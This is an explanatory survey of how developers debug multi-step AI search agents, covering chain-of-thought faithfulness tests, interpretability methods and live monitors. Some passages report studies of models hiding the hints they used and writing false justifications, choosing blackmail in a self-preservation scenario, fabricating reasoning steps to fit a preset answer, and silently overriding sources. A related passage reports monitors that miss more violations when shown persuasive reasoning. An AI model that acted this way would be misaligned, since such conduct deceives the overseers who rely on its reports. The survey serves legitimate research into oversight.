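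In April 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Young notes that the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time after this training.

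Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depends partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints in the form of a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, barely above chance.

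Young also found that models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that presented an answer as one they had given earlier. This kind of influence may be common in long chains, where a model constantly receives its own earlier conclusions. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thoughts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so the final answer is a poor substitute when a provider hides the thoughts.

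*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested commercial models in December 2025. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked afterwards, the models said in at least 97% of cases that they had noticed the hint, though a direct question may itself encourage a yes. The number of cases is nearly equal for most models, which suggests that the acknowledgment rates include runs in which the hint changed nothing. If so, they are not comparable with Young's.

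Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which draws on the safety documents for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not systematically report such results in its safety reports.

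These percentages don't measure the chance that a thought in a search chain is faithful. A hint in a multiple-choice question is something the model arguably should ignore, while a search agent is supposed to use the documents it retrieves. Acknowledgment rates can also vary widely with the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

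### Cutting the reasoning short

Another group of tests changes the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. According to Young, the effect varied substantially from task to task.

If removing half of the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model did not need that half. If the answer does change, the removed text affected it, but the model may not have relied on the reasons stated there. For example, a long chain of thought could help a model reach an answer even if one of its stated reasons had no effect.

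Cutting a search chain short can also point to the wrong step. Suppose a developer forces the footbridge model to answer immediately after step 4. It has chosen Lund but doesn't yet have the year his employer was founded, so it can only guess. If forced to answer after step 6, it will probably say 1902. The retrieved page changes the answer most, although the error was in the thought that led the model to search for it.

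### Running the reasoning again from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. They went back to the start of each sentence and generated 100 continuations. They kept those in which the new sentence had a different meaning from the original, and compared their answers with those of continuations that kept the original sentence. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

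$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\right],$$

where $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A'$ the answer after the replacement and $A$ the answer after the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

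Suppose that 90% of continuations from "the designer is Lund" answer 1902 and 10% answer 1987, and that the percentages are reversed when step 4 names someone else. The importance of step 4 is then

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76.$$

If the two distributions were 90/10 and 88/12, it would be about 0.002.

By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations appeared to matter most. This is probably because an earlier plan had already determined which calculation the model would do, much as step 4 determines the search in step 5.

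The main results come from 20 chains that one 14-billion-parameter model produced on ten mathematics problems, without searching. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of an average chain would take about 14,400 continuations. For a search agent, each continuation could include new searches, so a developer would have to limit testing to a few suspected thoughts.

A model may restate an idea after someone removes it. If the developer replaces "the designer is Lund" and the model names Lund again two sentences later, the original sentence will seem unimportant even though the idea was decisive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until a removed idea stayed out of the rest of the text, and counted how many interventions this took.

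They applied the method to a scenario in which models often resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive therefore probably did not drive the decision, although a reader could easily have taken it for the cause.

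The study also found that handwritten edits can understate how much a thought matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on how often it occurred. Sentences expressing similar ideas, sampled from the model at the same point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model ignored or overwrote the handwritten sentences more often than the sampled ones.

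This matters for replays because a developer who types "the designer is Moe" into step 4 is making a handwritten edit. If the replay still ends in 1902, the model may have ignored the edit. The developer could instead sample step 4 many times, choose a version that names Moe, and continue from there. The problem could be smaller in factual chains, because an inserted name may be harder to ignore than an inserted moral objection.

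### The dispute over counting mentions

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, they argue that written reasoning compresses a much larger computation and has to leave things out. A hint can influence what the model writes without appearing in the text. The reasoning would then be incomplete, but it could still help produce the answer.

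They tested three small models with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts counted as unfaithful because they did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the same texts. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and up to 60%. Training one model to forget individual reasoning steps changed at least half of the answers that could be tested this way. But many answers did not depend on the text. Even in the setting where removing it changed the most answers, 40% stayed the same.

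More direct evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning written without the hint, $c_h$ the reasoning written with it, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava compute

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

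The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning written when it was present. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The results were less consistent in larger models. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, reasoning written with a hint in the question's metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

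Macar and colleagues found a similar route with a different method. They took 40 reasoning texts in which a 14-billion-parameter model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and copied increasingly long openings into a version of the question with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint.

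Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They generated 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model at $k = 16$. They interpret the rise as evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning even when a single sample left it out. But if each sample independently mentioned the hint 10% of the time, the chance for 16 samples would be $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$, so a steep rise is compatible with rare mentions. They point out that the curve stayed nearly flat for the other two kinds of hint, but a very low mention rate could explain that too. Their automatic judge was also unreliable (36% precision, 31% recall), although their main findings held when they excluded every text containing words from the hint.

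The indirect effects show that counting mentions overstates unfaithfulness if the question is whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. But a developer may instead want to know where a mistaken belief came from. If page B led the model to Lund and the thought says only "the designer is Lund", the thought contributes to the final answer but does not identify the page. The mention rate is still useful for estimating how often such information will be missing.

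### What queries and results reveal

A developer can compare the written reasoning in a search chain with its queries and results, evidence that a multiple-choice answer does not provide. If step 4 named Moe but step 5 searched for Lund's employer, the developer would see that the query did not follow from the thought. If a thought attributed a date to page A, the developer could check the stored page for that date.

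Experiments that edit an agent's reasoning and check its next search are hard to find, but two studies of other agents suggest that actions follow the written reasoning closely. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of tasks in which an agent had to decide whether to move a file, which was locked in one task and unlocked in the other. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the history still showed that the file was locked. The models had moved the unlocked file about as often with their own reasoning, in 45 and 41 pairs respectively. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that editing the reasoning strongly redirected an agent's preferred action in a simple grid world. The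 preference usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so the later part of a long chain of reasoning may only elaborate on a decision already made.

Other experiments alter the documents that search agents receive. *DeepStress* (2026) lowered the quality of these documents. Agents based on GPT models generally searched more, especially at higher reasoning effort, while most specialized open-weight agents made few searches and changed little. An increase in searching is evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on the documents, regardless of what the agent wrote about them in its reasoning. If its behaviour doesn't change, the agent may have overlooked the problem or relied on what it already knew.

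Observable steps do not show whether the model took a fact from a page or from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without giving them any documents. DeepSeek's answers exactly matched the reference for 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B's for 18.58%. For the questions they answered correctly, a search that only confirmed an answer already in the model's memory could leave the same trace as one that supplied the answer.

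Deleting the page doesn't always resolve this. If the answer stays the same, the agent may also have read the fact at an earlier step, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note. The developer can learn more by altering a fact on the page, as Pothuru and colleagues did. Suppose the developer changed the founding year on the Nordbro page from 1902 to 1911. If most replays answered 1911, the model was following the page. If they still answered 1902, it probably relied on memory or another passage. Even an answer of 1911 shows only that the model follows the page when it conflicts with memory, since the two may have agreed in the original chain.

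### When memory wins over the right passage

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested such conflicts. They had four open-weight models answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents and kept only the questions each model got wrong. They then gave each model its wrong answer as its own earlier reply, along with passages from the benchmark. In one condition, the passages contained the correct answer. The control used the same passages in the same order but left out the earlier reply.

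Stating the earlier answer confidently lowered the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron by 16.1 percentage points, even though the correct answer was in the context. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer who saw the right passage followed by a wrong answer might think the model had misread the passage, when the earlier reply had caused the error.

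The effect was stronger when the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Among responses that committed to an answer, 81.8% repeated the model's earlier mistake when it had been stated confidently, and 58.6% did so when it had been hedged. Because the earlier answer appeared in the conversation, the experiment measures the influence of remembered information that is written down. It doesn't show how much the model would rely on the same memory rather than the passages if the memory had not been stated.

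In a smaller test with search tools, Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the right answer at the top of the first list of results, but the agents often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Developers should therefore check that a model received a page's text, not only its title and preview, before concluding that the model ignored the page.

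A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it has set a source aside. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled opposing sources. GPT-4o's most common failure was to override the source without saying so in its reasoning, which discussed the document's structure instead. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet often assessed whether the content was safe instead of working on the task, which looked responsible to someone who had not seen the original instruction. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, at 81.3%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

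### Which uses of a thought survive

Imperfect faithfulness affects some uses of a thought more than others.

| Use | Example | Is the thought enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to look | Step 4 names the wrong designer, so the developer tests it first | Yes, since a replay can check the guess |
| Finding a false statement | Page A contradicts "the designer is Lund" | Yes, together with the page |
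| Following an error forward | Step 5 searches for the employer of the person named in step 4 | Usually, since the query shows whether the error carried over |
| Finding the source of a belief | The thought cites page B | No, the developer has to delete or change the page |
| Ruling out an influence | No thought mentions what the model remembered about the bridge | No, because influences often go unmentioned |
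| Explaining a mistake | The thought says that page B seemed more reliable | No, unless removing that reason changes the choice |

The first three uses still work if the written thought isn't the reasoning the model used, because they treat the thought as a statement to check or as input to later steps. The sentence "the designer is Lund" is wrong whatever led the model to write it, and it is part of the model's input when it writes the next query. The other three uses rely on the thought to explain why the model wrote it. A citation is no more reliable for this purpose, since Khan and Bhuyan could sometimes change which passage a model cited by inserting four words into another passage.

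Convincing reasoning can also mislead whoever checks the chain. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model reviewed another's actions for violations. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result may not apply to factual errors in search chains. Still, a developer can reduce the risk with little effort by comparing the question, queries and retrieved pages before reading the model's explanation.

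## Looking inside the model during a multi-step answer

A written thought may not reveal whether the model took Lund's name from page B or remembered it from training. The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain that information, as well as evidence of a step the model took without writing it down. Ordinary traces lack both because tracing software records text, not activations.

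A language model processes text in layers, with a list of numbers for every token at each layer. In the first layer the list encodes little more than the token itself, and in the last layer the list determines the probabilities for the next token. In between, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks process the information at each token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token.

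A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, such as whether a passage describes a bridge that still stands. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. This resembles editing a written thought and rerunning the chain, but the researcher edits activations instead of words. An *attribution graph* maps how the parts of a computation influenced one another as the model produced a particular output.

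### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The model never wrote "Texas", so the researchers wanted to know whether it had taken that step internally or had memorized the answer.

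Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million *features* to imitate the feed-forward networks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of the features correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers labelled features by reading texts that activate them, then grouped features with related meanings.

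In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the same features in the real model.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
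| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weakened, but the Texas features hardly changed |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model continued with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The swap is the best evidence for an internal Texas step, because the model applied "capital of" to whichever state the researchers substituted for Texas. They sometimes had to make the change stronger when they inserted places that were not US states.

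The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route existed alongside a shortcut. *ADAG* (2026) tested the same question on Llama 3.1 8B by changing the strength of one group of features at a time. After a group labelled "Dallas Texas" was changed, Austin was still the most likely answer at 52.7%, followed by Oklahoma at 22.1%. These results also fit a mixture of routes, but they could also occur if the group missed some of the relevant features.

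A search chain can contain the same kind of unwritten step. If the footbridge model had gone straight from pages A and B to the query "Karl Lund's employer", the trace would contain no statement about who designed the present bridge. A graph for the first token of Lund's name might show whether features for the old bridge or the present one had made that token more likely.

Graphs can also expose written steps that were not the real reason for an answer. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model had a target answer before it finished its written reasoning. It worked backwards from that target and made up an intermediate value so that the written calculation would lead to it.

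### When an unwritten inference can fail

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked separately for each step in completing prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model first has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt does not name, and then recall who his mother was. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. If the activations point to Stevie Wonder, the model probably failed to recall his mother. If they point to another singer, the error came in the first step.

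Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies found evidence of genuine multi-step reasoning to varying degrees in different contexts. One likely cause of failure is the fixed number of layers. The model has to identify the singer early enough to leave layers for looking up his mother. Writing the name down removes this limit, because the name then becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

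*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, offers a way to read some of these intermediate results as words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

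where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying a new set of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

The lens often produced words that appeared in neither the input nor the output. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words included "halfway" and "done". In an example closer to search chains, the words indicated that the model had recognized suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in its input. When the researchers suppressed this set of representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled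 with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the words reflect something the model uses when it reasons, but suppressing so many representations at once can't show which word mattered for a particular answer.

The paper describes a form of patching that swaps the strengths of two words in the activations and leaves everything else the same. A developer could use it to test one word at a time. If swapping "Lund" and "Moe" just before the second query made the model search for Moe's employer, the internal choice of designer would have determined the search. The basic lens covers only single-token words, so it might not find a name like "Strandverk", though the paper also describes extensions for longer words and phrases. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise.

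### Copying from a page or recalling from memory

*ReDeEP* (2024) measures copying and recall separately in models that answer from retrieved documents. It identifies attention heads (Copying Heads) that carry information from the documents into the answer, and feed-forward networks (Knowledge FFNs) that add knowledge from training. When the model knew the right answer, the Copying Heads used the documents more accurately and the Knowledge FFNs contributed less than when it produced a false statement. ReDeEP detects false statements with a regression on these two signals.

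This comparison involves different questions, so it can't establish that relying on memory caused the errors. Harder questions could cause both the reliance on memory and the errors. A related method, AARF, allows a more direct test by giving more weight to the Copying Heads and less to the Knowledge FFNs within the same model. If this makes false statements rarer on the same questions, the original balance between the two probably contributed to them.

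ReDeEP might still miss the footbridge error. The model could have copied Lund's name accurately from page B and applied it to the wrong bridge, and the signals would then look like those of a well-supported answer. The signals would be more useful if the model had named Moe's employer before any search had returned it. When a page and the model's memory contain the same fact, both signals may be strong, so they would not show which source the model needed.

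Lindsey and colleagues found a different internal sign that a model may be about to fabricate an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model gave a false answer about which paper a researcher had written. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the default even though the model lacked information about the paper. Changing these features could also make the model answer as if it had information that it lacked. A search agent with the same mechanism might skip a necessary search because a name is familiar, although the study did not test search agents.

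### Scoring the steps of a failed run

Attribution graphs explain one output at a time, but a developer with a failed chain first needs to know which step to examine. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use activations to identify that step. Their method, SOAP, needs a collection of failed runs but no record of which step in each run was wrong.

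An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, reads each run. SOAP averages its activations over the tokens of each step, which gives one vector $v_t$ per step. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, to find the main directions in the vectors from the collection. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary steps. SOAP selects a group $C$ of them and computes

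$$S(s_t) = \frac{1}{q(v_t)+\epsilon}, \qquad q(v_t) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\langle v_t, V_c\rangle^2,$$

where $V_c$ is a direction and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly gets a high score.

The highest score often goes to a late symptom, such as an error message or a final answer that repeats an earlier mistake. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to the steps it depends on. It estimates the dependence $w_{i,t}$ of step $t$ on an earlier step $i$ from the attention that the reading model pays to step $i$ while processing step $t$. The final score is

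$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $B_i$ is a weighted average of the first scores of all later steps. Each later step's weight is its dependence on step $i$.

Suppose that steps 4 to 7 of the footbridge chain have first scores of 3, 2, 1 and 4, so the final answer looks most suspicious. Suppose also that steps 5, 6 and 7 depend on step 4 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Then

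$$B_4 = \frac{0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4}{0.8+0.1+0.2} \approx 2.3.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, the score of step 4 rises to about 4.4. The score of step 7 stays at 4 because no step follows it, so step 4 now ranks higher.

The table compares SOAP with methods that prompt a language model to find the decisive step from the text. None of them received the right answer to the task. Except in the first row, the figures are percentages of runs in which the method picked the exact step.

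| | Who&When, automatically generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 8.7 | 51.6 | 20.5 | 29.3 |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |
| SOAP with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.5 | 28.7 | 42.6 | 30.4 |
| Best text method with Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Best text method with GPT-4o | 38.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
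| Best text method with GPT-5 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| Random step | 12.1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |

When run on the same 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP was more accurate than every text method tested in all four sets. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than SOAP on the shortest runs but less accurate on the hand-crafted ones. Each test set contained only 29 hand-crafted runs, and the gap was about three of them. The study did not test DeFA, the text-based method of Deng and colleagues. DeFA scored 48.9% to 52.7% on all of Who&When, while SOAP's two Who&When results with Qwen average 43.5% when weighted by the number of runs. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and test sets.

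SOAP is also fast, taking 0.38 seconds per automatically generated run and 0.76 seconds per hand-crafted run on one high-end processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the text method that usually came closest. It ranks every step, which gives a developer a shortlist to read. The decisive step was among its top five in 50.6% of the hand-crafted runs.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step-level labels from a fifth of the runs (about 25 automatically generated and 12 hand-crafted ones) to choose the layer, the directions, the value of $\gamma$ and other settings. The paper's title nevertheless describes the method as working without such labels. Training an ordinary probe on the same labels gave accuracies of 43.9% and 20.7%, so SOAP made better use of them, but a developer would still need a few labelled failures to set it up this way.

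Passing scores backwards helped mainly on the short runs, where it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, compared with a rise from 33.3% to 34.5% on the hand-crafted runs. The gain on the short runs was largest when each step could pass its score to only one earlier step. When each step could pass its score to every earlier step that the model had read, accuracy was 40.2%, the same as when SOAP ignored attention and weighted all later steps equally.

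*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach by training on successful runs. Its method, OAT, learns how activations usually develop during these runs and flags steps in a failed run that depart from this pattern. It needed only 100 runs for training and was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-9B, OAT found the decisive step in only 16.7% of the automatically generated runs and 10.1% of the hand-crafted ones. Those tests may understate its value, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to find every step that contributed to a failure.

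### Whose activations, and what they prove

The agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, so SOAP used the activations of a different model that read the log afterwards. This works with any agent, but it can't reveal what the agent didn't write down. If Qwen read the footbridge log, its activations might indicate that "the designer is Lund" fits poorly with page A, but they could not show whether the original model had overlooked page A or remembered Lund from training.

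Studying the agent's own activations requires access to its parameters, which Anthropic has for Claude but a developer who pays to use Claude does not. Open models are easier to study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, uses a public set of about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B. A model of that size is much less capable than those behind current research agents, so findings about its reasoning may not apply to them.

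| Method | Whose activations | Preparation | Work for each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The model that wrote the output | Train a replacement model | Usually 1 to 2 hours of an experienced person's time, plus tests |
| Jacobian lens | The model that wrote the output | Average over 1,000 prompts | Multiply activations by a stored matrix, then read the words |
| SOAP | Any open model that can read the log | Collect failed runs and label some of them | Less than a second |

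With all of these methods, it is easy to mistake correlations for causes. Some of SOAP's accuracy seems to have little to do with errors themselves. On the hand-crafted runs, picking the step with the shortest vector was right 26.4% of the time, slightly more often than the best GPT-5 method. Averaging over a long and varied text can produce a short vector, so this result may partly reflect how the steps were written. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the directions from failed runs with random ones, SOAP still scored 33.3% on the automatically generated runs, well above the 12.1% for a random step. The failed runs therefore helped, but much of the accuracy did not depend on them. A high score is a reason to test a step by replay, but it does not explain what went wrong there.

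Attribution graphs can support causal claims only after someone tests them in the original model, and they explain only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in the successful cases, they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Whether these methods can handle hundreds of steps

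A developer can find a suspicious step by reading the text, then graph only the point where the model first wrote the wrong name. Graphing every token of a 10,000-token chain would take about five years of full-time work if each graph took an hour. Information passes from one model call to the next mostly as text, which a good trace already records, so internal methods only have to explain what happened within a call. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that someone who already has a hypothesis may be able to test it with simpler tools, such as probes. In the footbridge chain, the hypothesis would be that the model confused the two bridges at step 4.

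Even a single call late in a research chain is much harder to analyse than the Dallas sentence. Its input may contain tens of thousands of tokens, while the Dallas prompt had about ten words. The main question is often why the model used one passage and not another. That depends on attention, which the original graphs treat as fixed. For step 4, they might show that Lund's name came from page B, but not why the model attended to that page instead of page A. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features.

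The chance of a complete explanation also falls with each additional call. If graphs were informative for a quarter of calls, independently, they would explain all three model calls in the footbridge chain only 1.6% of the time. Labelling a graph also takes practice. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that working on the Dallas graph by hand took several days, compared with the one or two hours that experienced researchers at Anthropic usually needed.

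Length causes problems for faster methods too. SOAP gives its reading model at most 8,192 tokens and drops the oldest steps when a run is longer. The question-answering traces in TRAIL averaged about 287,000 tokens, so the model could read only about 3% of an average trace at once. If an error at step 10 first caused a visible problem at step 200, SOAP might already have dropped step 10, and attention could not connect the two. Models with longer context windows could reduce this problem. A larger model alone may not help, since SOAP was no more accurate with a 27-billion-parameter model than with the 9-billion one.

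*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* identifies related problems with methods that trace an answer back to individual input tokens. On long reasoning, these methods become extremely slow and tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input. In the footbridge chain, such a method might trace the search for Lund's employer to the thought in step 4 and stop there. The paper's method, FlashTrace, is designed to trace back to the original input quickly even when the reasoning is long.

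The Jacobian lens may be easier to apply to long chains, because researchers compute its matrices once per model and can then use them on any text. But a chain of 60,000 tokens in a 50-layer model would produce three million ranked lists of words, too many to read by hand, so a developer would need software to search them for a name such as Lund and report where it first appeared.

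## Watching a chain while it runs

Most debugging starts after a chain has ended, usually when someone already knows its answer is wrong. A live monitor is a program that checks each step while the chain is running. If a monitor had detected the mistake at step 4 of the footbridge chain, the software could have intervened before the search for Lund's employer.

A monitor has less information than someone who debugs a finished chain. Without the later steps, it can't determine whether the agent was about to correct itself. The run's outcome is also still unknown, and in many runs every step is sound. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TraceElephant, reading one step at a time found the decisive step little more than half as often as reading the whole trace. Even that test was easier than live monitoring, because every run in it had failed.

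A monitor also has to work quickly. If the agent's next step only reads a page, the chain can continue during the check and go back if necessary. If the next step sends an email, the software has to wait for the check to finish.

### What a monitor can check

None of the checks below requires the right answer to the question.

| Check | What the software compares | What it could catch | When it misleads |
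|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The new thought and the retrieved passages | "Lund designed the present footbridge" | The thought is a sound inference that no passage states |
| Repeated query | The new query and the previous one | A second search for Lund's employer in other words | The first wording was poor, so a small change is useful |
| Stale results | The new results and all earlier ones | A search that returns pages A and B again | The agent is checking a fact on purpose |
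| Drift | The new query and the original question | A search for the history of canals | A later hop needs a name that the question does not contain |
| Falling progress | The documents so far and the conditions of the question | Ten searches without finding any employer | The judge accepts the wrong person as the designer |

Soudani and colleagues turned the last four checks into numbers. Document novelty is the share of the results at turn $t$ that the agent has not retrieved before:

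$$\mathrm{Nov}_t = \frac{|D_t \setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}.$$

If a search returns five documents and four of them are old, novelty is 0.2. Criteria coverage measures how many of the question's conditions the evidence has settled:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} W(c,t),$$

where $C$ is the set of conditions and $W(c,t)$ is 1 for a condition that is fully covered, 0.5 for one that is partly covered and 0 otherwise. For the other two checks, a separate model converts each query into a vector $e_t$ and the original question into a vector $e_x$. Query diversity is $1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$, which is close to zero when the agent repeats itself. Similarity to the question is $\cos(e_t, e_x)$, and a very low value is a warning of drift.

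These four numbers measure whether a search is making progress, not whether it is right. The footbridge question has three conditions: the designer of the present bridge, the designer's employer and the year that firm was founded. After step 3, page A settles the designer, so coverage is one third. The second search returns a new page about Lund, so novelty is high. A careful judge would leave coverage at one third, but a judge that made the agent's mistake would raise it to 1. The chain would then look finished just as it was about to give the wrong answer. Only the check for unsupported claims directly addresses the error at step 4.

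A monitor can also use the model's own uncertainty. Soudani and colleagues describe two earlier systems, FLARE and DRAGIN, that start a search when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it is writing. This would help when the model is guessing, but not when it misreads something with confidence.

### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is a warning, such as an instruction in the context to check which bridge Lund designed. This adds little overhead, but the wrong thought stays in the context. That could be a serious disadvantage, since Pagadala and colleagues found that a model's own earlier mistake can mislead it even when it has the right passage.

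The software can instead search again with a different query, which suits a chain that lacks evidence. In the footbridge chain, a new search might return another page about Moe, but the model already had page A and misread it.

Rolling back removes the wrong thought by restoring a checkpoint from before step 4 and letting the model try again. The software should also change something, for example by restating the full question, or the model may repeat the error. A rollback can't undo anything the agent has done in the outside world.

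A person may be able to settle the matter in seconds by reading page A. But the chain has to wait until someone is free, and a person can answer only a limited number of these requests a day.

### Redirecting a stalled search

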